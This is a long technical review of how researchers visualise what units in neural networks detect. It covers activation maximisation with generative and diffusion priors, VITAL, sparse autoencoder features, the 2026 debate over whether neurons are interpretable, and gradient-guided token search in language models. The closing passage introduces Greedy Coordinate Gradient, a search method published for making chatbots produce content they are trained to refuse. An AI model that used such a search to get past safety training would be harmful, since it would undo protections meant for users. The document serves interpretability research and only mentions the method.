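x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a realistic image of any kind. The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, or the activation of a hidden unit if that is the target. The last term adds random noise so that the process keeps producing varied images.

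Earlier methods are special cases of this update. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives plain gradient ascent, which leads to fooling images. Even a simple regulariser amounts to an assumption about which images are common. Using an L2 penalty, for example, amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image.

Nobody can calculate p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of log p(x). A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, can estimate this gradient. If R(x) is the network's output for x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, the gradient is approximately (R(x) − x)/σ². For instance, if the network makes a pixel brighter, the image would probably be more realistic with that pixel brighter.

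The most successful version applied this to the generator's code:

z ← z + ε₁(R(z) − z) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(z))/∂z + N(0, ε₃²)

The method computes R(z) by generating an image from the code and passing that image back through the classifier layer that the generator had learned to reverse. The ε₁ term pulls the code towards R(z). When Nguyen and colleagues made ε₁ large, the images lost the features specific to their class. The researcher therefore sets the balance between realism and activation by choosing ε₁.

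The added variety can correct a unit's label. Earlier work had identified unit 196 in the fifth layer of AlexNet, another image classifier, as a face detector. Sampling images for this unit produced human and dog faces, but also the windows of a house and a flesh-coloured patch beneath something like green hair. A learned prior does not always prevent fooling images. When the target was a caption, some results were unrecognisable even though the captioning network gave them high scores.

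### Optimising a prompt

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps, usually under the guidance of a text prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, used one as the generator and optimised the prompt:

t* = arg max over t of the average over z of f(G(z, t))

Here z is the starting noise and t is a soft prompt, a list of numbers that replaces words and need not correspond to real ones. The method draws new noise at every optimisation step, because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern would not work with others. It uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, so passing gradients through the whole process is practical.

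For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers but no bee, while the 2016 generator produced bees. DiffExplainer also produced dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled" and the US flag for "flagpole". Pennisi and colleagues argue that the 2016 generator can produce only the kinds of image it was trained on, so it may hide a classifier's reliance on background.

The flowers suggest that the "bee" output responds to flowers, but they do not show that it responds more to flowers than to bees. As the paper acknowledges, the search can get stuck at a local maximum that depends on its random start. In a more convincing test, the experimenters deliberately biased an age classifier by training it on faces in which each age group came from a single ethnic group. The images generated for each age showed the corresponding ethnic group.

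One hundred graduate students in computer science also rated, from 1 to 5, how closely synthetic images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for those from feature attack, a method that alters an image to increase a unit's activation. The difference was statistically significant, but 3.08 is near the middle of the scale and indicates only moderate resemblance.

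Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the prompt to real words because people cannot read a soft prompt. They give BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, a sentence with blanks, preceded by adjustable numbers that influence which words it chooses. A diffusion model generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier evaluates the image. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation.

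The gradient was often too weak to be useful after passing through so many components. The method therefore records which word has given the best average result in each blank, and also trains the choice towards that word. For prompts with several optimised words, this addition raised the average number of images that activated the target class from about 12 in 100 to about 75.

The test covered 30 ImageNet classes, half chosen for features that belong to the object and half for spurious features, such as a typical background. For the object classes, DEXTER's prompts succeeded in 87.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for the class name alone. For the classes with spurious features, DEXTER's prompts succeeded in 63.0% and the class name alone in 43.1%. Optimisation thus helped mainly where the classifier relies on something the class name does not describe. However, results varied greatly between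 classes, and the test included only 15 of each kind.

DEXTER also turns its images into a written report on the classifier. A vision-language model captions 50 images for a class, and another instance of the model uses the captions to describe possible biases. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from those in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. Raters who knew about these biases gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5, and scored reports on the balanced classifier slightly lower.

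The reports scored 0.90 on a measure of text similarity to reports written from the actual training photographs. Two reports on faces by the same model in the same format would probably be similar anyway, so this score is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative result is that the classifier's activation rose when the experimenters added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt.

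The words also helped repair a classifier. A standard dataset for recognising blond hair contains few blond men, and a classifier given ordinary training on it reached only 47.7% accuracy on its worst subgroup. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to identify the neglected images, then trained a classifier that gave more weight to weak subgroups. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to 91.3%, close to the 90.0% achieved by a method that used the true subgroup labels.

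### Guiding the sampling directly

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, dispense with the prompt. They look for a distribution of images, q, that activates the unit to a chosen average level m while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another:

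minimise KL(q‖p), subject to the average of f(x) under q being at least m

The solution is q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βf(x)), where β increases with the required activation level. If 90% of natural images give an activation of 0 and 10% give an activation of 2, the second group makes up 45% of the new distribution when β is 1 and 86% when β is 2. An image's weight relative to p(x) rises smoothly with its activation, without a cutoff. The gradient of log q(x) is the gradient of log p(x) plus β times the gradient of f(x), which is the same balance of realism and activation as in the 2016 update.

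Their method, EnergyDPS, samples from this distribution with a diffusion model. At every step, the model estimates the finished image. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation for that estimate and shifts the noisy image in the direction that would increase the activation. This is slow and uses a lot of memory because it requires many diffusion steps.

Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts lose information about internal units because a prompt can produce only some of the possible distributions of images. An output class such as "bee" has a name, so some prompt probably comes close to the ideal distribution. An internal feature may be a particular curve or texture, or a mixture of things, for which no good description exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, the best prompt departs further from natural images than the ideal distribution does, by at least the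 KL divergence between the closest prompt distribution and the ideal one. This minimum would be zero if some prompt matched the ideal exactly, so the size of the loss has to be measured.

The researchers compared three methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation, then measured image quality with two automatic metrics, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two AI models also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it.

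| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

Human raters scored EnergyDPS highest by about a point, and both AI models also rated it highest. Its NRQM score is almost the same as DiffExplainer's. The results support only part of the argument about prompts, because DiffExplainer's prompts excited the features to nearly the same activation but its images were less clear. None of these measures shows whether the concept raters saw is the one the feature detects, and the scores do not include natural examples.

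### Matching the activations of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object to generative priors because it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator. VITAL optimises pixels without a generator. It makes the activations in several layers resemble those that real photographs produce, instead of maximising one activation.

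For an output class, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs of that class as references. For an internal unit, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. In each channel, it sorts each reference image's activations by size, then averages the sorted lists across references. The largest average becomes the target for the position where the synthetic image has its largest activation, the second largest becomes the target for the position with the second largest activation, and so on. The search reduces the squared differences between the synthetic image's activations and these targets.

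Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 5, 1, 4 and 6 in the synthetic image, and the sorted average for the references is 0, 0, 1 and 6. The targets are then 1, 0, 0 and 6, so the search keeps the strongest response and suppresses the other three. This discourages the repeated patterns common in ordinary activation maximisation, because a channel seldom responds strongly everywhere in a real photograph.

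Matching activations alone would also reproduce the background. If a unit detects animal ears and most of its reference images show grass, the channels for grass would be active too. For internal units, VITAL therefore uses attribution to give each activation a relevance score, and multiplies the activation by that score.

Görgün and colleagues compared methods on several networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their results for the class images of a ResNet-50. The two accuracy columns show how often the ResNet-50 itself and CLIP, a separate model that links images with text, assigned an image to the intended class. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of real activations.

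| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | FID (lower is more realistic) | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL, but FID favours both methods because it compares activation statistics, which they optimise. CLIP is a more independent measure, and VITAL scores far higher on it. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). This suggests that the images are clear and typical, but it doesn't show whether the network uses everything in them.

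For 90 internal units, Görgün and colleagues also compared the activations from synthetic images with those from each unit's 50 strongest natural examples. A randomly chosen synthetic image had a higher activation than a randomly chosen natural example about 56% of the time for VITAL and 26% for MACO. MACO, which is designed to maximise activation, therefore produced less of it than VITAL, which is designed to imitate real activations. MACO's own constraints limit its activation, and more realism does not always mean less activation when the methods differ.

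Their main user study had 58 participants and three parts:

- In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well images from each method reflected it, for ten classes. VITAL received far more scores of 4 and 5 than the others.
- In the second, they rated how well images for ten internal units matched real image patches that strongly activated those units. VITAL again did much better than MACO, the only competitor in this part.
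- In the third, they described nine images in their own words, without any hint. A language model measured how close each description was to the correct class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

The second part favours VITAL because VITAL used the same kind of patches as references. The third is the most convincing because participants had to recognise the content unaided. But even if they recognise a hamburger in an image for "hamburger", the classifier may not need everything visible in that image.

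In a smaller study, 42 participants predicted how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For nine internal units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 recipe. For four output classes, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, and 92.9% with MACO. Predicting a unit's behaviour is closer to the purpose of an explanation, but the study tested few units and reported no comparison with natural examples.

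### Separating the unit's contribution from the prior's

VITAL's images of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, show that a more realistic image can be less faithful to what the classifier uses. The image made without relevance scores contains a whole mushroom. The one made with them shows mainly the cap and the colour of its spores, without the stem. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off: people find the complete object easier to understand, but the reduced image is closer to what the classifier uses. They left out relevance scores in their standard images of classes, so those images may contain parts that do not matter to the classifier.

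They also added photographs of other classes to the references. Adding 20 of these lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3% and made the images visibly worse, but the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. The references therefore affect an image's appearance in ways that cannot be detected from the network's own label. The attribution problem that Görgün and colleagues raised about the generator also applies to this method, even though it has no generator.

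Zhou and colleagues provide a similar example with a diffusion model. While sampling for one DINOv3 feature, they added a second objective that made the image match a fixed text. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the image changed markedly as the match with the text grew stronger. They present this as a warning against mixing a task into the study of an internal feature. It also means a high activation doesn't determine much of an image's content, and a prior can determine the rest.

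A 2016 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports the use of learned priors. They trained three networks, each on the 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They then used the same generator to produce images for all three networks. The images for the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred to match, while those for normal classes often looked natural. The generator evidently does not force every image to have a normal layout, normal colours and sharp detail.

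However, each of these networks had to distinguish a normal bird from an altered one, so the alteration was essential to the task. The experiment shows that a property the unit depends on can appear in the image, but not that properties it does not depend on will be absent. The same applies to DiffExplainer's age classifier, for which ethnicity was a reliable clue to age.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether associations from the language or diffusion model might bias DEXTER's results. They started the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still found features of the right class. This is evidence against errors from a bad starting point, but every run used the same diffusion model, so its biases could still affect all the results.

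Researchers could test for unnecessary details more directly by repeating the search with generators trained on different photographs. A detail that appears with only one generator probably comes from that generator. They could also replace the target network's weights with random ones, as *Feature Accentuation* did with a hand-set penalty, to see what the generator produces without a trained target.

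To test whether a particular detail matters, researchers can edit the finished image and measure the activation again. If they can erase the wings from a synthetic bird without changing the activation, the activation did not depend on the wings in that image. The edit must look natural enough that its artifacts do not affect the unit. The result applies only to the image tested, so researchers must repeat the test on many images, including real photographs, to draw a general conclusion.

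## What to maximise: neurons, directions and dictionary features

A search usually returns one image that strongly activates a unit, but the unit may respond to other things too. Restarting from new noise often produces a similar image, so researchers have looked for ways to generate varied ones. The varied images share an obvious element for some units, but for others they show things as different as cats and cars. Such cases led researchers to maximise combinations of units instead of single units.

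### Several images for one unit

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. It describes each image by a Gram matrix, a table that records, for every pair of channels in a layer, how strongly the two are active in the same places:

G_ij = sum over positions of a_i × a_j

Here a_i is the activation of channel i at a position. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images, p and q:

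C = −Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} (G_p · G_q) / (‖G_p‖ ‖G_q‖)

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two tables have the same proportions. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation in all the images.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and an image has two positions. If both channels have an activation of 3 on the left and 0 on the right, every entry in the table is 9. Moving the fur and eyes to the right together leaves the table unchanged, so the similarity stays at 1. Putting the fur on the left and the eyes on the right changes two of the four entries to 0, and the similarity falls to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not moving the same combination to a different position.

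For unit 97 of the layer mixed4a in InceptionV1, this produced four different curved patterns. For unit 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, it produced several kinds of ball. But pushing the images to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, so a detail that appears in only one image is weak evidence about the unit. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For example, the method does not neatly separate a football and a tennis ball into different images, as a viewer might want.

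Real photographs can provide a more natural division. In multifaceted feature visualisation, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune placed similar photographs close together on a two-dimensional map and grouped them into clusters. They then started a separate search from each cluster, so that each search would lead to a different facet of the unit, such as a close-up or a distant view. *Feature Visualization* reports that this had limited success. Wei and colleagues instead clustered activations recorded over a whole training set and optimised an image to match the centre of each cluster. If a unit responds to something that the dataset lacks, neither method will have a cluster for it, but a diversity term could still find it.

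### The cat and car unit

Unit 55 of mixed4e, another layer of InceptionV1, became the standard example of a unit with no obvious theme. When its images are optimised with a diversity term, some show cats, some foxes and others cars, and its natural examples are similarly mixed. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Images that seem unrelated might share something that viewers have missed. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test for this with varied images. For example, a unit that responds to cats and cars might be detecting sleekness. If so, some of the images should contain other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets, but in experiments like this only cats and cars turned up. *Zoom In* also concluded that such a unit was not responding to a shared feature, because the images showed the eyes and whiskers of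 cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. However, these tests can rule out only the common themes that somebody has thought of.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a layer with only two neurons, A and B, might be part of a network that has to recognise three things. Cats activate A, boats activate B, and cars activate both, so later layers can still tell the three apart. But the activations also look like those for a car when a cat and a boat appear together. If that rarely happens, the network gains a third feature with few errors, but A now responds to both cats and cars.

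*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network has to recognise only cats and cars. Training might still produce a layer in which cats activate only A and cars activate both neurons. A would then respond to both cats and cars, even though the layer had enough neurons to represent each separately.

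### Weighted sums of units

In either case, a combination of neurons may be a better target than one neuron. The activations of all the neurons at one position form a list of numbers, the activation vector h. A direction v assigns a weight to each neuron, and the target becomes the weighted sum:

f(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + …

Choosing a single neuron means giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. In the three-feature example, maximising A could produce a cat or a car. Maximising A − B favours the cat, which scores 1, over the car, which scores 0. Maximising A + B favours the car, which scores 2, over a cat or a boat alone, which each score 1. However, a picture with both a cat and a boat would also score 2.

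Maximising a weighted sum of neurons is almost the same as maximising one neuron, since the gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. *Feature Visualization* combined a unit for black-and-white images with one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. It also shifted the weight from one unit to another in small steps, which gives some idea of how the two interact. But a layer has hundreds of neurons, so there are far too many combinations to try, and in 2017 nobody knew how to choose the meaningful ones.

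An earlier result had already raised doubts about whether neurons deserved special attention. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the real images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions. The random directions seemed just as meaningful. If that is right, a theme in a neuron's top images does not show that the network uses that neuron as a separate detector, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons would have yielded a theme too.

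Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought their own experience broadly fitted both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They picked their published examples by hand for being interpretable, so the examples don't show how often random directions are. Neurons seem to be better targets than random directions, although a coherent set of images is a weak test of a target.

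### From an activation vector back to an image

One way of choosing a direction is to take it from a real photograph. The photograph produces an activation vector at every position in a layer, and each vector shows which combination of neurons the network used there. Feature inversion searches for an image that would produce a similar vector. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) applies it to InceptionV1 with the following objective, where v is the vector from the photograph and h is the one that the synthetic image produces:

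(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This objective multiplies h · v by the nth power of the cosine similarity between h and v. The extra factor is needed because h · v can be large even when the activations in h are in the wrong proportions. Let v be (1, 1), meaning that two neurons were equally active. A synthetic image with activations of 10 and 0 has a dot product of 10, while one with 4 and 4 has only 8, so maximising the dot product alone would select the image that leaves out the second neuron. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so with n = 1 the scores become 7.1 and 8, and the balanced image scores higher.

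*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also found that whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, could improve the images, but it could not fully explain why.

Repeating the process at every position gives a grid of small images, one for each patch of the photograph. A patch with a dog's ear might produce an ear-like image, while a patch of lawn produces a grassy texture. The grid shows what a layer retains about each part of the picture, but only for that photograph.

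### Activation atlases

An activation atlas extends feature inversion to a million photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds one as follows:

1. Run one million randomly chosen training images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In a layer with 512 channels, each vector has 512 numbers.
2. Use a dimensionality reduction algorithm, such as UMAP or t-SNE, to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
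3. Draw a grid over the map and average all the vectors in each cell.
4. Apply feature inversion to each average, and put the resulting image in the cell.
5. Estimate which class each cell supports most, and add that class as a label.

In the last step, the method multiplies each activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation, then adds up the products. This linear approximation works reasonably well in late layers, but the labels in early layers can be almost arbitrary, because a simple texture has no consistent effect on the final classification.

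In the atlas for mixed4c, a middle layer, one corner contains the eyes, fur and noses of mammals. Below it are animals' backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. Text and people appear elsewhere on the map. Comparing layers also shows how features combine. Sand and water occupy separate areas in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, they appear together in one cell.

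An atlas can also suggest how the network arrives at a class. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water appears to be important for distinguishing the two classes. The article also uses an atlas to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark". A single-neuron image would be unlikely to prompt such a test, because it does not show which other neurons are usually active at the same time.

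The atlas includes only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it cannot show responses to unusual inputs, which was one of the original reasons for synthesising images. The flat map can also place vectors close together that are far apart in the layer's full space, and a path that looks smooth on the map, such as the one from water to rocky cliffs, may not be smooth in that space. If a cell contained vectors for two unrelated things, feature inversion would still produce a picture of their average, even though that average might match no real photograph.

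### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also derives directions from data, but instead of averaging whole vectors it tries to break each one into parts. It converts an activation vector h into a list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = max(0, Wh + b)

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The autoencoder learns W, b and c, and each d is the direction of one dictionary feature. Training favours accurate reconstructions with few active features. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons, so if a layer stores cats, boats and cars in two neurons, each of the three could have its own entry.

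To visualise a dictionary feature, researchers attach the trained autoencoder to the network and maximise one entry of z. The image passes through the network to the chosen layer and then through the first half of the autoencoder, and the gradient returns by the same route. The regularisers stay the same. A dictionary feature is usually inactive, and its gradient is then zero, so a search that starts from noise may make no progress. Maximising the sum before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero avoids this.

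Researchers can also maximise d · h, the dot product of the feature's direction and the activation vector. The two targets can produce different images because the weights in W have to distinguish the feature from similar ones, while d is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers who publish images of dictionary features should therefore state which target they maximised.

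*SALVE* (2025) uses the features of an autoencoder trained on an image classifier as its targets. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026) does the same for a diffusion model. A diffusion model's activations change between denoising steps, so the researcher has to choose a step as well as a feature.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that sparse autoencoders could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features that each respond to fewer things. These features are attractive targets for visualisation when a neuron's own images are confusing. However, the autoencoder is a second model that reproduces the layer only approximately, and the dictionary size the researcher chooses affects how specific its features are. A large dictionary might have separate features for cats and cars even if the original neuron detected a single shape that both contain.

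### Vision transformers

In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a channel is an obvious target because it applies the same detector at every position. A vision transformer offers more candidates. It keeps a vector of numbers for each patch of the image, and each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, an attention step moves information between patches. It compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which patches are relevant, then passes on vectors called values. Next, a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately. Its hidden layer is usually several times as wide as the patch's vector and applies a non-linear function to each neuron.

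*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi et al., 2022) applied activation maximisation to different parts of vision transformers. Maximising queries, keys or values produced images that were hard to interpret, but maximising neurons in the hidden layer of the MLP produced recognisable ones. As in convolutional networks, early layers responded to simple patterns and late layers to objects. In transformers trained on images with captions, some neurons responded to ideas more than to any particular appearance, so a single image of such a neuron is especially likely to mislead.

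The arithmetic of attention helps to explain the difference. Queries and keys affect the result only through their dot products, so applying the same rotation to both would leave the network's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in a query to mean anything on its own. In the MLP, rotating the hidden layer would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron individually.

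Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a related argument about transformers in general. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vectors that the layers add to, but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream has much more need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. On this view, individual MLP neurons would be reasonable targets, and only the residual stream would need learned directions.

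Recent work on vision transformers has often used dictionary features, as Zhou and colleagues did for DINOv3. Yamauchi and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of target can matter a great deal. Images optimised for a transformer's neurons seldom kept the original label, while those optimised for dictionary features almost always did. An image can keep the label without showing everything that a feature responds to, but such a large difference suggests that those neurons were poor targets.

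### Did neurons need replacing?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped to establish the case against neurons, withdrew much of that case in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, recommends studying neurons directly instead of training a second model first.

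Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car unit, one of the examples he reinterprets, detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises his interview in MIT Technology Review. The search for other sleek things does not count against this interpretation, because a V shape need not be sleek.

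Activation maximisation alone cannot test the new reading's predictions. If a V is enough to activate the unit, a plain drawing of one should do so, as should other V-shaped objects. Removing the V from a photograph of a cat should also lower the activation more than removing the whiskers. If only cats and cars activate it, the V may be one of several things the unit requires, and "V detector" would be as misleading a label as "cat detector". The furry legs in the earlier images also need an explanation. If Cammarata is right, the neuron was a suitable target, but people described its images wrongly.

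Cammarata also revisits the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original explanation was that later neurons would recover the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but superposition may still occur there.

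For the network's late layers, Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks used superposition to cope with a shortage of neurons, the smaller versions should have contained more arbitrary mixtures of features.

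This is the most relevant evidence for image classifiers, but it concerns retrained networks. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although the least readable neurons seemed to have expanded into neighbouring concepts rather than random ones. Anyone who visualises the original InceptionV1 will therefore still find late neurons whose images are hard to read. The percentages also depend on a judgement about what counts as "easily interpretable".

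Most of the other evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. InceptionV1's neurons cannot output negative numbers, but many newer networks have neurons that respond strongly in both directions, and the two directions may mean different things. Researchers have to search for the lowest activation of these neurons as well as the highest.

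In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model could use it to predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. The descriptions could also help in writing text that activated the neurons strongly.

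These results partly support activation maximisation, because they suggest that a neuron's strongest responses have most of the influence on later layers. They do not show that every neuron is a good target. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and the 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test.

In a reply later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the finding about weak activations generalises. The reply tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire had tested, the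 share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18% when the count included a sub-network that is always active. These results do not contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But nobody could inspect images or text for 286,000 neurons to explain one step of a model's output, so readable neurons are not necessarily useful targets.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would find computer security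 and the Bible, and might well call it polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

Activation maximisation has the same limitation because it searches only for inputs. Varied images that activate a neuron may look unrelated even though they all have the same effect on later layers, so it is worth checking that effect before replacing the neuron with a dictionary feature. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still contribute different ones on different occasions.

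Critics have mostly objected to Cammarata's broader conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata accepts that some people have exaggerated the claims, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

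Hilton's objection could be correct even if nearly every neuron has a good description, because knowing what the parts detect does not explain what they do together. For the narrower problem of choosing a target, the practical comparison is between neurons, which are available without further training, and directions that need training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made this comparison in language models. Neurons selected to detect harmful text generally did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

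## Finding text that activates units in language models

The dispute over neurons now mostly concerns language models, where activation maximisation is harder to apply. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent relies on small steps, such as gradually changing a pixel from green to red, but text does not allow them because there is nothing halfway between the words "green" and "red".

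A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of continuous numbers learned in training. In principle, a researcher could optimise these embeddings as if they were pixels, but would then have to turn the result back into words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* and found that the optimised embeddings were far from those of any real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. When they replaced the optimised embeddings with the nearest words, the resulting text activated the units less than text found by searching a large corpus of real writing.

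### Ranking replacements with a gradient

The gradient can still suggest which words are worth trying. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each with an embedding of two numbers:

green = (0, 1), blue = (1, 1), red = (2, 0)

The text currently contains "green", and the gradient of the unit's activation at that embedding is (3, 1). The estimated effect of swapping in another word w is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the embeddings:

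estimated change = (3, 1) · (e_w − e_green)

This gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for "red" and 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 for "blue", so "red" ranks first. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the text, so researchers can score the whole vocabulary at every position without running the model on each alternative.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two embeddings. Suppose the activation for an embedding (a, b) is really 3a − a² + b. It is then 1 for "green", 2 for "red" and 3 for "blue". Both swaps raise the activation, as predicted, but "blue" is better. Search methods therefore use the gradient only to make a shortlist, then run the model on candidates from the shortlist and keep the best. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots produce content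 they are trained to refuse.

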